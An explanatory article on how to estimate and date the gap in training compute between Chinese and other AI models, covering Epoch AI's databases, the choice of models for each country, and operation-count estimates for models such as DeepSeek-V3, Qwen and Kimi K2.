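# How far Chinese AI models lag in training compute: estimating and dating the gap from model databases

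## What a training-compute lag is and who measures it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A training-compute lag is the time, in months or years, between one country's developers reaching a given amount of training compute and another's reaching it. Analysts mostly calculate it for China relative to the United States. They rely on public databases, above all those of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Many of the numbers in those databases are estimates because developers often do not publish the actual figures.

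A model's lag in training compute can differ widely from its lag in performance. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Epoch AI gives it 145 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has 147 points, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap, so Kimi K2 Thinking was roughly seven months behind in performance. But its training took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which scores only 126 points on the index. In training compute, the Chinese model had still not reached a level that OpenAI passed thirty-two months earlier.

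The gap can legitimately be dated by compute, which is an input, or by performance, which is an output. Between 2023 and 2025, developers learned to get much more performance out of each operation, so the two lags can differ. Epoch AI has published an average capability lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023 and, in January 2025, a compute gap of about two years. Claims about how far behind China is should therefore specify which lag they mean.

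The compute figures in this example are also uncertain. Epoch AI grades its estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-4 as "Likely", which means within a factor of ten, so the fivefold difference between them is smaller than the possible error in either. The example uses a model as old as GPT-4 partly because Epoch AI lists the training compute of o3 and most other leading American models of 2025 as unknown.

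### Training compute and why researchers count it

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A big model has hundreds of billions of them. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, a computer runs trillions of tokens through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error.

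Each pass consists of additions and multiplications, which are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. (FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed.) Training most language models takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Epoch AI uses the well-documented example of Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on two trillion tokens, giving a total of 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI deliberately keeps the count crude by not adjusting for numerical precision, so an operation on a 16-bit number counts as much as one on a 32-bit number, even though the 32-bit operation is more exact and usually slower.

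Many recent models complicate the rule because they are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token. The largest open version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, but only the 22 billion active ones enter the calculation. Training on the same text with all 235 billion active would have taken more than ten times as much compute. A model with a very large number of parameters can therefore take relatively little compute to train. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max has about a trillion parameters, yet Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is below the estimate for GPT-4.

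Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge and mostly general collection of text. In post-training, which Epoch AI usually calls fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model with selected examples, human feedback, or practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI defines training compute as the total for both phases. It also records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, but that column has an entry for only 260 of 3,731 models.

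A training-compute lag compares individual training runs. It leaves out chips used for failed runs, small experiments, producing synthetic training data, and answering users. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The lag can be short between two countries whose total stocks of chips are far apart, if the one with fewer chips concentrates them on a few runs.

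In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) named compute, data and better algorithms as three drivers of progress in machine learning, and focused on compute because it is the easiest to quantify. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, so compute is a usable but imperfect proxy for progress. The EU's AI Act also uses this measure, placing extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

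Training compute is useful for measuring a lag mainly because it has grown fairly steadily. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. If growth is steady, the ratio between two amounts of compute can be converted into a length of time.

The growth rate of training compute depends on which models an analyst includes. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI looked at 15 systems and found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Three years later Alex Lyzhov extended their list and concluded that growth had nearly stalled, because GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, had used only 1.5 times the compute of the largest run of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, with a separate, slower trend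 among the very largest models, which doubled about every ten months. They attributed the earlier disagreement to small samples and the assumption of a single trend, but they were not confident in their own division between large and ordinary models.

### Epoch AI's databases and their users

The database that Epoch AI now maintains began with those 123 systems. By late November 2026 it held 3,731 models, going back to the 1950s. Epoch AI had a training-compute figure for only 1,429 of them, or 38%, so most entries cannot be used to compare compute.

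The full collection, called AI Models, contains a smaller set of notable models, 1,128 at the same date. Epoch AI flags a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, gathered many citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. The notable set is older and better known than the full collection, and Epoch AI extended its documentation to the rest of the collection only in July 2025. Chinese models have less often qualified as notable, so Epoch AI used the full collection when it compared compute growth inside and outside China in January 2025. Two other subsets depend on compute alone: frontier models, whose training runs were among the largest at the time of their release, and large-scale models, which took more than 10²³ FLOP to train.

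Epoch AI runs an automated search for new releases every week, and its staff add others by hand. It aims to enter major models within two weeks. It also keeps adding older models and revising estimates, and it updates the free download of its database daily. An analyst's result therefore depends on the day they downloaded the data, and repeating the same calculation six months later may give a different answer.

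Many people encounter these numbers secondhand. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey of the field, took its counts of notable models from a snapshot dated February 12, 2026. It counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China for 2025. The report also plots the training compute of selected American and Chinese models. In its plot, the American models have higher training compute, but the report warns that the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated" because American developers have not reported their compute.

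Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* is an interactive chart of the same set, which the site last retrieved on November 26, 2026. One version colours each model by whether the developer reported its training compute or Epoch AI estimated it. Most reuses of the data omit this distinction. Smaller publishers process the data further. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of all notable models for each year and shows each country's share. The United States and China together hold nearly all of it. Poleg cautions that the totals describe Epoch AI's selection of models and are not a full count of national investment.

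These charts share one set of underlying estimates, so they don't separately confirm an American lead in compute, and an error in one estimate affects every chart that includes it. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is the largest estimate in the database's published summary, and it has the lowest confidence grade, "Speculative", which allows an error of about 31 times in either direction.

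### Four measures of a gap

Suppose that the largest training run in country A today takes 64 units of compute, and the largest in country B takes 4. The largest runs in A grow fourfold every year, while those in B double. Counting years from today, the two histories and their continuation look like this:

| Year | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
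| Country B | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The compute ratio is the leading country's training compute divided by the other's on the same date, here 64 / 4 = 16. Calculating it requires no assumption about growth, but the result is not a length of time.

The look-back lag is how long ago the leader was at the trailing country's present level. For example, if country B is at 4 units now and country A, the leader, was there two years ago, the look-back lag is two years. Calculating it requires only the trailing country's present level and the leader's past levels.

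Catch-up time is how long the trailing country needs, at its own growth rate, to reach the leader's present level. B doubles every year and needs four doublings to get from 4 to 64, so its catch-up time is four years, twice the look-back lag calculated from the same data. Despite the name, B will not have caught up with A by then, because A's largest run will use 16,384 units in year four, and the ratio between them will have grown from 16 to 256. Catch-up time is also a projection, so it will be wrong if B's growth rate changes.

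The first-match lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the first release from the trailing country with at least as much training compute. Country A's model from three years ago took 1 unit, which country B matched a year later, for a lag of one year. B has only now matched A's model from two years ago, for a lag of two years. B has not yet matched A's model from last year, so that lag will exceed one year. This measure has the advantage of needing no fitted trend line, but it can depend on the compute estimate for a single model, and it has no value yet for the most recent leading models, which people ask about most.

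The choice among the three time measures matters because growth rates differ. If training compute had grown fourfold a year in both countries, all three would give two years. Epoch AI's two-year figure from January 2025 was a catch-up time, the time Chinese models would need to reach the level that models from the rest of the world had already reached. Compute outside China was growing faster, so a look-back lag from the same trend lines would have been shorter. A capability lag is the same kind of delay, measured with test scores instead of training compute.

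### Export controls

The number matters politically because the US government restricts the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Chinese companies do have less compute to work with. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan attributed this to the export controls, weaker and scarcer Chinese chips, and a shortage of capital. The case for the controls assumes that fewer chips mean smaller training runs, and that smaller runs mean weaker models. A compute lag is evidence about only the first assumption. The second became more doubtful in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Decoder reported the view of Anika Somaia, a Google DeepMind employee,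 that export controls and the huge American investment in data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. In the same week, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had called for tighter controls because, it said, Chinese rivals were closing the gap by training on the outputs of American models without permission. The lag also comes up in arguments about whether American companies are far enough ahead to slow down for the sake of safety. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) reply that the present gap is little help in answering this, and that what matters is how the gap would change if the Americans did slow down.

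### The steps of an estimate

Getting from a database to a lag takes four steps, and a weak choice at any of them carries through to the end.

1. Choose the models that stand for each country. This means picking a database and a snapshot, deciding which country a model belongs to, and deciding whether the frontier is the single largest run or a group such as the ten largest.
2. Estimate the training compute of each model. Some developers publish it. For the rest, analysts work from the model's size and training data, from the chips and the running time, or, when a developer discloses almost nothing, from the model's test scores.
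3. Convert the estimates into time, using one of the measures above. Look-back lag and catch-up time usually also require a growth rate, and so a fitted trend.
4. Attach an error. Epoch AI's best grade, "Confident", still allows a factor of three. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, being wrong by a factor of three about the trailing country's largest run shifts the look-back lag by about eight months, and being wrong by a factor of ten shifts it by about seventeen.

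## Choosing the models that stand for each country

Estimating the lag starts with a list of models for each country. Epoch AI's database has two main lists, the notable models and the full collection, and the choice between them matters more for China than for the United States.

### Why the notable models under-represent China

A model has to meet only one of Epoch AI's criteria for notability. It can qualify with more than 5,000 citations. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. A model can also qualify by advancing the state of the art, which normally means setting a record on a recognised benchmark. Epoch AI's staff can also add a model that they judge equally notable for some other reason.

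The criteria have changed. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, which describes the database as of early 2024, set the citation threshold at 1,000 and had no cost criterion.

Several of these criteria work against a country that is behind. The second-best model in the world at a task sets no record, however much compute it took, so a Chinese developer a few months behind an American one has to qualify another way. Citations take years to build up. The cost threshold rises with the most expensive runs, which are mostly American. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives a reported cost of about $6 million for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Once the most expensive run costs more than $600 million, a new $6 million model no longer qualifies on cost.

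Epoch AI therefore used the full AI Models collection for its January 2025 comparison. To be included, a model needs only reliable documentation, a component that learns, and evidence that it was trained.

### The January 2025 sample

Epoch AI took its snapshot on January 7, 2025, when the collection held 2,361 models. Some important models lacked compute figures, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Epoch inferred values for 11 models from their test scores. It then dropped every model without a publication date or a compute figure, and reported that 2,233 remained. This count is puzzling because it implies that about 95% of the models had a compute figure, while only 38% of those in the current, larger database do. The discrepancy probably didn't affect the result, because a model without a compute figure can't rank among the largest.

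Epoch AI then classed a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in the People's Republic of China, which gave 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. This rule counts a joint project between a Chinese and an American university as Chinese, but not a model from an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

The 1,748 other models come from the rest of the world, so Epoch AI's two-year figure measures China's lag behind all other countries, not just the United States. This can make China look further behind, because the ten largest runs outside China on any given date must be at least as large as the ten largest American ones. The difference is probably small, since most of the very largest models are American.

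Epoch AI also removed two outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which are programs for playing the board game Go that the British company DeepMind published in 2017. Rahman, Owen and You reported in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (2024) that the two programs took more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and that no other model used a similar amount until 2020. If the two programs had stayed in, they would have held two of the top ten places outside China for years and kept smaller language models out of the sample.

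Separate fine-tunes were also removed. Med-PaLM, for example, is a medical version of Google's language model PaLM. Its training compute includes PaLM's pretraining, so listing both would count the same computation twice. The rule covers many entries, since Epoch AI now names a base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in the database.

From what was left, Epoch AI kept each model that ranked among the ten largest in its group when it came out. Models stayed in this rolling top 10 selection even after larger ones overtook them, so each group ended up with far more than ten. Finally, it kept only language models and multimodal models (which handle images or sound as well as text) released since 2018. The final sample had 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

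The order of the last two steps matters. Epoch AI ranked models of every kind together before picking out the language models. If it had picked out the language models first, the sample would have included the largest ones from 2018 and 2019, which were still small compared with the largest models of other kinds. Language models grew rapidly as they caught up, and that growth would have influenced the trend.

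### Finding the largest Chinese models

The accuracy of a top 10 depends on how thorough the search for models was. Epoch AI's staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites, and missing a large Chinese model makes China look further behind than it is.

The early database relied heavily on literature reviews, conference papers and suggestions. In 2024 Rahman and colleagues searched in English and 15 other languages for every model above 10²³ FLOP. They translated terms such as "chatbot" and "trillion parameter" into Chinese, searched for them on Baidu, and recorded any AI models mentioned in the first 100 results. They also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank models on Chinese-language tests. The Baidu searches found many large models new to them, whereas scholarly searches found none that the other methods had missed. Their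 final list had 81 models, of which 43 were American, 19 Chinese and 6 British. Another 86 models might have passed the threshold, but their developers had not published enough to confirm it.

Epoch AI later ran a narrower search for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough chips: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It checked other developers more briefly. It also looked through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and searched standard benchmarks and leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of three models known to be above the threshold: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra.

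For Chinese developers, Epoch AI used two more leaderboards, CompassRank and CompassArena, and a lower score threshold. It estimated the training compute of every model that scored higher than models such as Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B, which are known to have taken just under 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

The resulting list runs to mid-2025 and has 33 models. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. Two are French, one is Saudi, and the other 26 are American if Google DeepMind counts as American. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, including the Chinese video generators Kling and Seedance.

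This method finds models mainly through their test scores, so it can miss a very large run that produced a mediocre model. The lower bar for Chinese models reduces that risk. But three of the four Chinese models on the list came from companies outside the seven that Epoch AI reviewed in full, so the result for China depended heavily on the leaderboards and the brief checks. In January 2025 Epoch AI acknowledged that its coverage of China might still be worse, but thought the problem was limited at the frontier. That seems reasonable for the largest one or two Chinese models, whose developers usually want attention, but less certain for the ninth or tenth.

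### One model or ten

A comparison of single models can change a lot when one model is left out. In the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest Chinese estimate is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for GLM-4-Plus. The largest from elsewhere is 4.6 × 10²⁶, for xAI's Grok-3, so the compute ratio is about 13. Without Grok-3, the largest non-Chinese estimate is 1.5 × 10²⁶, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and the ratio falls to about 4. If GLM-4-Plus is left out instead, the ratio rises to 18. Leaving it out would be defensible, because Epoch AI inferred its figure from test scores.

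Comparing more models makes the ratio less dependent on any one of them. The geometric mean, an average suited to quantities that differ by large multiples, gives a ratio of 6.6 for the four largest estimates on each side. Removing Grok-3 lowers that to 3.8, a much smaller change than the fall from 13 to 4. Both comparisons are incomplete because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for several of the American models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

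Epoch AI chose the top 10 for its January 2025 analysis because a rolling top 1 would have left very few models to fit a trend to. When it tried the top 1, the growth rates changed only modestly. But a top 10 partly measures how many developers can afford a large run. If one Chinese company matched the largest American run while the other nine places stayed the same, a top 10 would show only a small part of the change. Dating when a Chinese developer first reached a given scale requires the single largest run, despite its uncertainty.

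Epoch AI's documentation defines "frontier model" in two ways, so the term alone doesn't determine which models to choose. *Data on AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2025) defines it as a model in the top 10 by training compute at release. The current guide to the database's columns uses the top 5, which only 138 models have reached.

### Models that belong to several countries

Analysts who use the same database treat international projects in different ways:

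| Source | Treatment of a model with developers in several countries |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2025 | Chinese if any developer has its headquarters in China |
| Rahman and colleagues | A separate "multinational" group |
| Stanford HAI | One full count for each country with an author's institution |
| Poleg | Compute divided equally between the countries |

The most important case is Google DeepMind, which has roots in both the United States and Britain. Rahman and colleagues counted DeepMind's models as British until its merger with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational afterwards. Epoch AI now lists both countries for Google DeepMind's Gemini models. Comparing China only with models listed as purely American would therefore leave out a leading American developer. Comparing China with the rest of the world, as Epoch AI did in January 2025, avoids this problem.

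Dividing a model's compute between countries works for calculating a total, because it counts each operation once, but not for finding each country's largest run. Splitting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP equally between two countries credits each with a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither country carried out a run of that size.

Poleg needs the division because his chart compares yearly totals. A country's total depends on how many of its models are in the database as well as on their size, so ten medium runs can equal one very large one. The total also leaves out models without a compute estimate, which in recent years have mostly been leading American models. For both reasons, the American and Chinese shares of a year's total can't be converted directly into a lag in months.

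### Release dates and unreleased models

Estimating a compute lag also requires a date for each model. The database has one main date field, which Epoch AI fills with the date of publication, announcement or release. If only the year is known, Epoch AI enters July 1 of that year, which can be wrong by up to half a year.

Even for well-known models, the choice between publication date and release date can shift a comparison by months. Epoch AI lists o3 as published on December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and released on April 16, 2025. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the two dates are less than three weeks apart. The delay from o3 to Qwen3-Max is therefore about eight and a half months by publication date and just over five by release date.

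Training happens before release. When Epoch AI compared companies' research spending with their training runs, it matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. If developers in both countries wait equally long between training and release, the lag in release dates equals the lag in training. If American developers wait longer, release dates make the training lag look shorter than it is.

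The database doesn't require a model to be available to the public. Stanford HAI found that about one in six notable models from 2024 were unreleased. Epoch AI included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth in its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was still training it, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵. But the database can include only models that somebody has disclosed. Rahman and colleagues noted that laboratories may keep large models secret, and didn't know how many had. The databases can therefore be used to estimate the lag between disclosed training runs, but the lag between all runs could be longer or shorter.

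### Why counts of notable models don't measure the lag

The best-known comparison based on these data is a count of each country's notable models. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 40 from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from France, using a snapshot from March 17, 2025. The next year's edition counted 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15.

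China's count had actually fallen. In the newer snapshot, Stanford HAI found fewer releases in 2025 than in 2024 in every major region, so China's revised count for 2024 must have been above 30. Epoch AI had added many older models between the two snapshots, which raised the worldwide total for 2024 from 61 to 98. The latest year tends to look low in any snapshot because Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. In the 2025 edition, the worldwide total appeared to drop from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. A year later, the figures for those same two years were 119 and 98.

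Even a complete count would not measure a compute lag, because it gives small and large models the same weight. Two countries could each release 50 notable models in a year while one country's largest training run used ten times as much compute as the other's. Counts also depend on how often companies release new versions. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, and Alibaba had 11, more than a third of China's total.

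## Estimating compute from published model size and training data

Training compute is easiest to estimate when a model's developer publishes both the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, as several leading Chinese developers do. Counting six FLOP per parameter per training token then gives a rough total.

### Where the six comes from

Most of a language model's parameters are weights on connections between artificial neurons. For example, a small layer with three inputs and two outputs has six connections, and so six parameters. To calculate each output, the computer multiplies each input by its weight and adds the product to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter, or 12 for the whole layer.

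In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers from the error in the forward pass's prediction, doing two calculations with each weight. The first finds how the error would change if the weight changed, which determines how to adjust it. The second finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the computer needs for the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition per weight, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter, twice as many as the forward pass. Together, the two passes take six operations per parameter for every token.

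Adjusting the weights takes a few more operations, but the computer does this only once per batch of tokens. Meta used batches of four million tokens for Llama 2, so the adjustments added negligible compute per token.

The formula in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, also includes the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, as a factor. Developers often report the total number of tokens processed, which already includes any repeats. An analyst who knows only the size of the dataset has to multiply by the number of epochs, which Epoch AI has for 809 of its 3,731 models. If a developer went through the data twice and the analyst assumes one pass, the estimate is half the true value.

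When a developer has published enough detail, Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute by counting operations rather than from chips and running time. The hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, so the guess alone can change an estimate by a factor of 1.7. The two methods can still agree well, as they do for Llama 2. *Records*, Epoch AI's guide to the database's columns, gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from chip-hours at 40% utilization, close to the 8.4 × 10²³ from parameters and tokens.

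An operation count relies on the developer to report the amount of training data accurately. Anyone can download an open model and count its parameters, but they can't tell from the download how many tokens the developer trained it on.

### Chinese models with both numbers published

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The calculation is:

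6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different formula for training compute and gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ for the same model. This supports the arithmetic but doesn't verify DeepSeek's published model size, because both formulas start from it.

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report on the model, lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot's more exact parameter count of 32.6 billion gives the same rounded result.

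Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is a dense model, so it uses all of its parameters for every token. Alibaba reported 72.7 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has about a ninth of DeepSeek-V3's total parameters but took more than twice as much compute to train. Alibaba doubled the training data to 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, but the largest open version has only 22 billion active parameters, so it took less compute than Qwen2.5-72B, at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

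*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, while V4-Flash has 13 billion and was trained on 32 trillion. DeepSeek revised V4-Pro in August 2026. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) still lists 49 billion active parameters for the revised version, so any increase in its training compute must have come from additional training.

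| Model | Year | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operation count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32 billion | about 31 trillion, including Kimi K2's | 6.0 × 10²⁴ |
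| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Qwen2.5-72B remained the largest training run among these seven models until 2026, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeded it by only about a quarter. This doesn't show that compute stalled across the whole Chinese frontier, because the table includes none of the four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list of runs above 10²⁵ FLOP.

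DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated pretraining compute is 3% below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Including almost any of the compute used outside pretraining could put the model above the threshold.

The formula is harder to apply to some 2026 releases. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek lists the model's active parameters as "8B/16B", so the formula gives either 48 or 96 billion operations per token, and an analyst would have to know how much of the training ran at each size. Analysts can't use the formula for Kimi K3 because, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot disclosed neither the model's active parameters nor its training data at launch.

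### Using total parameters by mistake

The most common mistake with the formula is using the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. These models contain many small networks called experts, and a selection mechanism sends each token to only a few of them. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Kimi K2 selects eight of its 384 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token. The parameters of the other 376 experts are not used in the forward or backward pass for that token.

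Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters in the formula gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high. The model would appear to have taken nearly three times as much compute as GPT-4, and more than any Chinese model on Epoch AI's list. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, this error shortens China's look-back lag by about 22 months. The same mistake makes the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, 33 times too high.

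The mistake is easy to make because companies advertise the total parameter count. Sources also sometimes disagree on that total. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts DeepSeek-V3 at 685 billion parameters by including 14 billion in an add-on module that helps the model predict more than one token ahead. In the same paper's plot of forward operations per token against total parameters, dense models lie close to the line of two operations per parameter, and mixture-of-experts models lie far below it.

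Total parameters do affect how good a model is. Moonshot trained a series of small models with the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts, and the models with more experts made better predictions. A model that used one expert in eight needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy as a model that used one in 48. Moonshot therefore gave Kimi K2 54% more total parameters than DeepSeek-V3, although K2 took slightly less compute to train. Ranking the two models by total size would put them in the wrong order for training compute.

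### Attention and embeddings

Even with the right parameter count, six operations per parameter is an approximation. Its main omission in pretraining is part of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the tokens before it. Comparing two tokens takes arithmetic but involves no parameters, so the rule does not count it. The number of comparisons per token grows with the length of the sequence the model processes at once.

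The rule also counts some parameters that aren't used in arithmetic. A language model's embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The computer looks these numbers up without multiplying them, so Epoch AI counts the step as zero FLOP. Including these parameters matters most for small models. One example in Epoch AI's guide is the model from "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Counting layer by layer gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, whereas the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, because embedding tables hold 62 million of the model's 213 million parameters. Leaving those out lowers the rule's estimate to 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

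DeepSeek's own staff have published counts for much larger models. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give the training cost per token of four models for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The table compares their counts with the rule, in billions of FLOP per token:

| Model | Active parameters | Rule | DeepSeek's count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
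| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

Comparing tokens with each other in attention takes the same number of operations however many experts a model activates, so it makes up a larger share of the compute in a model with few active parameters. This is consistent with the figures for the two DeepSeek models. The lower figure for Qwen2.5-72B is harder to explain, because attention can only add operations and the embedding table is too small to account for the whole shortfall.

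At 250 billion FLOP per token, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The correction shortens the look-back lag by less than a month if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year.

Attention requires much more computation when sequences are long. In the Kimi K2 report, Moonshot calculated that doubling the model's attention heads, the parallel units that compare tokens, would increase the operations needed to run it by 83% at a sequence length of 128,000 tokens. If doubling the heads roughly doubles the operations used for attention, attention must already account for about five-sixths of the total at that length, and the rule would miss most of the arithmetic.

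Developers have so far limited the effect by using long sequences for only a small part of training. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 in two short stages. Based on its published batch sizes, those stages covered about 126 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. They took about 4% of the chip-hours, roughly five times as many per token as ordinary pretraining. Some of that difference may be because chips run less efficiently on long sequences.

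Newer designs also need less compute for attention. DeepSeek calculates that on a sequence of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2, despite having more active parameters. Longer sequences therefore don't necessarily make the rule less accurate.

### Continued pretraining

A larger error can arise when a developer builds a new model on an old one. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot made the model by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, then on about 0.7 trillion tokens in longer sequences of up to 262,144 tokens each. Counting only the new tokens gives about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including Kimi K2's original pretraining raises the total to about 6.0 × 10²⁴. The choice between these totals shifts the look-back lag by about five months.

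Epoch AI counts the base model's pretraining, as it does for Med-PaLM, so Kimi K2.5 should get the higher figure. The database's training time column, however, leaves out the time spent on a previously published base model. Multiplying Kimi K2.5's training time by the speed of its chips would therefore miss about half of the total compute.

Continued pretraining is also hard to classify as either pretraining or fine-tuning. Epoch AI counts training as fine-tuning if the developer calls it that, or if the developer clearly used a pretrained model in a separate phase. By the second criterion, Kimi K2.5's training on 15 trillion tokens could count as fine-tuning, even though it was about as large as all of Kimi K2's pretraining. The choice doesn't affect total training compute, but it would greatly change the figure in the separate column for fine-tuning compute.

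Other additions add little compute. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2.5's image-processing component separately on a trillion tokens. Moonshot started from an existing component with about 400 million parameters, so the rule gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the total.

### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's total is meant to include post-training, but developers seldom publish the token counts needed to calculate it, so an operation count for a Chinese model usually covers only pretraining. Leaving out post-training made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, because it took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%.

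Reinforcement learning has since become a bigger part of training. The model generates many attempts at a problem, which a program or another model scores, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Generating a token takes a forward pass, which uses two operations per active parameter. Training on that token takes the usual six, for a total of at least eight. Attempts that the developer discards still use two per token.

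Epoch AI's guidance allows a compute total to be based on either chip-hours or gradient updates, the steps in which training adjusts the parameters. Chip-hours normally include the time spent writing attempts, while a count of updates leaves it out.

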